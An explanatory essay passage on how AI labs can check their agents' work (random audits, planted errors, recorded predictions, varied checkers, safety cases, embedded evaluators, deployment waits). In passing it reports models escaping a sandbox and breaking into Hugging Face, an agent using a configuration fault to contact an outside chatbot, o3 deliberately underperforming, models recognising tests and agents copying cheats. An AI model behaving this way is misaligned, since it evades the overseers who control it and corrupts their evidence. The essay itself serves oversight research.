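If 5% of papers contain an error, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are ten thousand papers or a million. People can therefore still audit agents that write papers faster than anyone can read them. Rarer errors take more checks for the same chance of finding one, with 299 needed at an error rate of 1% and about 3,000 at a rate of one in 1,000. A scientist who checks one paper per working day would need 12 weeks for 59 papers and about 12 years for 3,000.

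An audit can also correct the AI's grades. In the earlier example, a biased AI judge gave the company's sales emails an average of 7.8 when all of them deserved 7. Suppose supervisors regrade 100 random emails without seeing the AI's grades, and their grades scatter by about a point. They will find that the AI grades about 0.8 too high, give or take 0.2. The managers can subtract this bias from the AI's average and see that the emails haven't improved.

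Audits often fail because people tend to check the cases an AI has flagged instead of a random sample, so they miss the errors it passed. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a modelling study of teams that include AI agents, gives the example of a software team that changes which code goes to human reviewers, then discovers that its evaluations cover only the code people reviewed. An audit also has to wait for the outcome, which for contract renewals could take two years. And it can't catch a mistake that lies in the company's actions rather than in its records. Every entry about large and small offices was accurate, so an auditor would have approved them all.

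### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting known errors in the work. The number of errors the checker finds doesn't show this on its own. Suppose a lab hides 40 errors in its agents' work, and an AI reviewer finds 30 of them along with 60 real ones. If the reviewer is as likely to find a real error as a planted one, it finds 75% of both, so the work contained about 80 real errors and about 20 remain. If it is only half as likely to find a real error, the work contained about 160 and about 100 remain. People can plant only the errors they think of, so the estimate of 20 is probably too low.

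The lab also has to submit the same work without the planted errors, because AI referees may object to sound work too. In the alphaXiv experiment, they objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones.

The main drawback is the time experts spend writing believable errors. Someone might also act on a planted error before the lab removes it. Agents shouldn't be able to learn from planted errors, since Vaid found that rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it.

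OpenAI used a version of this method to test a new monitoring system. It replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes the actions they missed as low-severity. Real failures are more believable than invented ones, but OpenAI already knew about these, so the test is weak evidence about failures that no monitor has caught.

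Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of these people combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the results of its reward programmes from April to September, and recorded the goal as completed in October.

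Outsiders are a useful standard, even if the automated system finds more weaknesses, because their mistakes have partly different causes. If the system finds 50 weaknesses and the outsiders find 30, with ten in common, the outsiders have found 20 that the system missed. If the two searches are independent, there are about 50 × 30 / 10 = 150 weaknesses in total, so 80 remain undiscovered. If both searches tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the true total is higher. A company that stopped rewarding outsiders because its own system found more would lose its best measure of what that system misses.

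### Predictions recorded before the results

People can easily explain a result after seeing it, or rerun an experiment until the score looks good. A team can make both harder by taking a few minutes beforehand to write down what it expects, how many times it will run the experiment and which result would change its mind. METR used recorded forecasts to show that programmers had misjudged AI coding tools.

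Recorded predictions also reveal overconfidence, and AI agents can make enough predictions to reveal it quickly. Suppose an agent regularly gives its ideas an 80% chance of working, but only 60% do. About 30 predictions would usually be enough to show the gap. A manager who makes one forecast a quarter would need more than seven years to make that many, while a lab's agents might do it in a week.

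The method fails if the agent can run the experiment first and write the prediction afterwards. The lab therefore needs to keep the predictions where the agent can't edit them, and have its software log every run. The method also fails when a prediction influences its own result. For example, the school that retrained its model until it forecast a 50% pass rate would have had very accurate predictions, because they influenced the pass rate.

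### Test sets kept out of development

Developers who keep the version of a model that scores best on a test are partly selecting for luck, as on Chatbot Arena. A lab can remove that luck from the winner's score by retesting the winner on new questions that nobody used in development. Those questions stop being a fair test once the lab uses them to choose between versions, so it has to keep paying people to write more. They may also leak, as benchmark answers did in the alphaXiv experiment. If the same AI model writes the old and new questions, both sets can have the same bias.

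A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is kept secret. One possible remedy is to test it on replays of real work. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), before OpenAI's staff start using a new model for ordinary work, the company replays records of work done with its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. These replays should be harder to tell from real use than invented scenarios.

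### Random retests of rejected ideas

A lab that drops an idea after a weak test may never discover that the idea was good. It can estimate how often this happens by picking rejected ideas at random and testing them properly.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a small experiment, that about 42% of the ideas a lab rejects after a quick experiment would have worked. If the lab retests ten of them with larger experiments that detect 95% of real effects, about four will succeed on average. If only 5% of rejected ideas were good, as the managers may have believed, four or more would succeed about 1% of the time. Ten retests would therefore be enough to cast serious doubt on the quick experiments.

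If researchers choose which rejected ideas to retest, they will pick the ones they still like, and the results will show little about the rest. The main drawback of retesting is that most retests will go to bad ideas if the lab's quick experiments are reliable. Retests also fail if the same flawed AI judge grades them, since it will probably reject good ideas again for the same reason. With a sound measure of success, retesting would have exposed the coffee company's mistake about small offices.

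Rejections can also go out of date. In one of Wang's simulations, teams that kept all their evidence about which working method was best earned 0.480 per task, compared with 0.452 for teams that discarded it. But when the ranking of the methods reversed, keeping the old evidence made teams slower to adapt. AI labs often face such changes, since an idea that failed with last year's model may work with this year's.

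### Checkers that make different mistakes

A second AI model from the same family may add little, because it has usually learned from similar data through similar training and so shares many of the first model's errors. A lab can choose a better combination by planting errors and counting how many each pair of checkers catches. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors. A second model from the same family also catches 80, but only two of the 20 that the reviewer missed, so together they catch 82. A program that reruns the code catches just 50, but these include 12 of the 20, so the reviewer and the program together catch 92.

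A different company's model isn't necessarily independent either. Wang points out that separate model names don't show whether errors are independent, and describes a case in which public records aren't enough to tell whether two reviewers share errors or one copies the other. For example, suppose two reviewers are each wrong about 20% of the work, and both are wrong about the same 12%. They may share a blind spot, or one may copy the other's verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. When the lab hides each reviewer's verdicts from the other, the overlap will fall to 4% if one was copying, but stay at 12% if they share a blind spot. This test takes little effort and also prevents the copying.

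Using several checkers can produce more false alarms. Wang also finds that learning which arrangement of reviewers works best can reduce mistakes but cost more than the better arrangement earns. No set of checkers will catch a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the delivery deadlines missing from the coffee company's route problem.

### Which practices have been tried with AI?

Some of these practices have direct evidence from AI systems, while the case for others comes mainly from research on people and organisations.

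| Practice | Evidence from AI | What is carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Comparisons of agents' papers with their logs, though an AI did much of the grading | The sampling calculation, which applies to any work |
| Planted errors | Flaws planted in scientific papers, and OpenAI's replayed failures | Little |
| Recorded predictions | METR's trial for people's forecasts, but only isolated cases for agents' | The hope that agents will report more honestly |
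| Held-out tests | Inflated scores after answers leaked or developers picked the best of many versions | Little |
| Retests of rejected ideas | Agents that never returned to ideas they had dropped, which shows the problem but doesn't test the remedy | Theory and experiments on the hot stove effect |
| Varied checkers | Measured overlap between AI judges, code checks on AI criticism, and Wang's simulations | Little |

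Most of this evidence concerns whether a practice can expose an error. A lab may still fail to act on it, as when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

### Safety reviews and safety cases

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI describes the safeguards it has strengthened since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before staff can use the model for ordinary work and another before its public release. Outside parties also test the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI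 Foundation's board oversees them.

A review that approved every model would be no evidence of safety, just as the Horizon convictions were no evidence of sound software. So it is encouraging that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The company accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring system requires about 20% extra computing.

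Many of the new measures limit the damage from an error without showing whether the lab's beliefs are correct. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is a great improvement, but only for problems the monitors detect.

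OpenAI also tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, so AI again supplies the feedback. A gap that these models can't find may be obvious to the next model, and a model could fail on purpose, as o3 once did in a chemistry test. OpenAI could measure this risk by leaving a known gap in a sealed copy of the system and checking whether the models report it.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further, towards the safety cases already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in other industries.

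Arguments in a safety case can fail together if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a case has three arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But suppose all three rely on the model not recognising tests, and this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, all three arguments fail, so the chance that all three are wrong is at least 5%, which is 50 times as high.

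In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects pressure for progress to turn weak cases into a "stamp of approval", and warns that blocking dangerous models at the point of use may be too late. This is a strong objection to treating a safety case as permission to proceed, but a weaker one to using it as a record, because a lab that writes down its assumptions gives outsiders something specific to test.

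### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that labs should slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He admits that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei's remedy is to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

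*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that the law require them. OpenAI has started a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Such access could fix the main weakness of METR's August review, that the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Evaluators inside a lab could draw a random sample of transcripts, plant errors for the monitors to find, and choose which rejected concerns to reinvestigate. If the lab chose the transcripts, the evaluators would still be relying on its selection of the evidence.

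Embedded evaluators take up lab employees' time and create a security risk, and few people have the skills to do the work. A lab that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and evaluators who work beside its staff for months may adopt their assumptions. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could mislead both. Evaluators who want to search millions of transcripts will need AI models to help, and if they use the lab's own models, they may miss the same things the lab did.

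### Are the delays long enough?

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Whether a wait is long enough depends on how quickly errors come to light. The table shows the chance that an error is discovered during the wait, for different median discovery times, assuming an undiscovered error has the same chance of being found each day.

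| Typical time to discovery | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| 7 months | 5% | 18% | 26% |

The GPT-4o error came to light in three days, partly because the public was using the model, while the January break-in by Claude took about seven months to come to light. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from faults in those models, but users can't report the faults either, so Anthropic will depend more on its own tests and on evaluators.

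Critics have concentrated on how little the waits would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more dismissive, arguing that even if the point of no return were six model generations away, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

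These figures measure how much later powerful AI arrives, not how much evidence a lab gains. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues. Yet evaluators could use all six weeks to study the existing models before the next one starts training. Häggström's 84 days would be less useful for testing than the total suggests, because they are split into six separate fortnights, and a month-long test wouldn't finish in any of them. Evaluators could complete it afterwards, but by then the new model would already be helping to build its successor.

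Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what the time is for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, probably with an international agreement, because researchers don't yet know how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Two weeks might be enough to check a model with existing methods, but not to invent better ones.

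A fixed wait can end before evaluators have finished checking a new model. A lab could instead keep the model out of capabilities research until they had completed an agreed set of checks. A 14-day wait contains ten working days, so six auditors who each checked one result a day could complete 59 checks if they were ready to start at once. If they could recognise every wrong result, they would have a 95% chance of catching an error that affected 5% of the model's results. The lab would need about 300 auditors to have the same chance of catching an error that affected one result in 1,000 in the same period.
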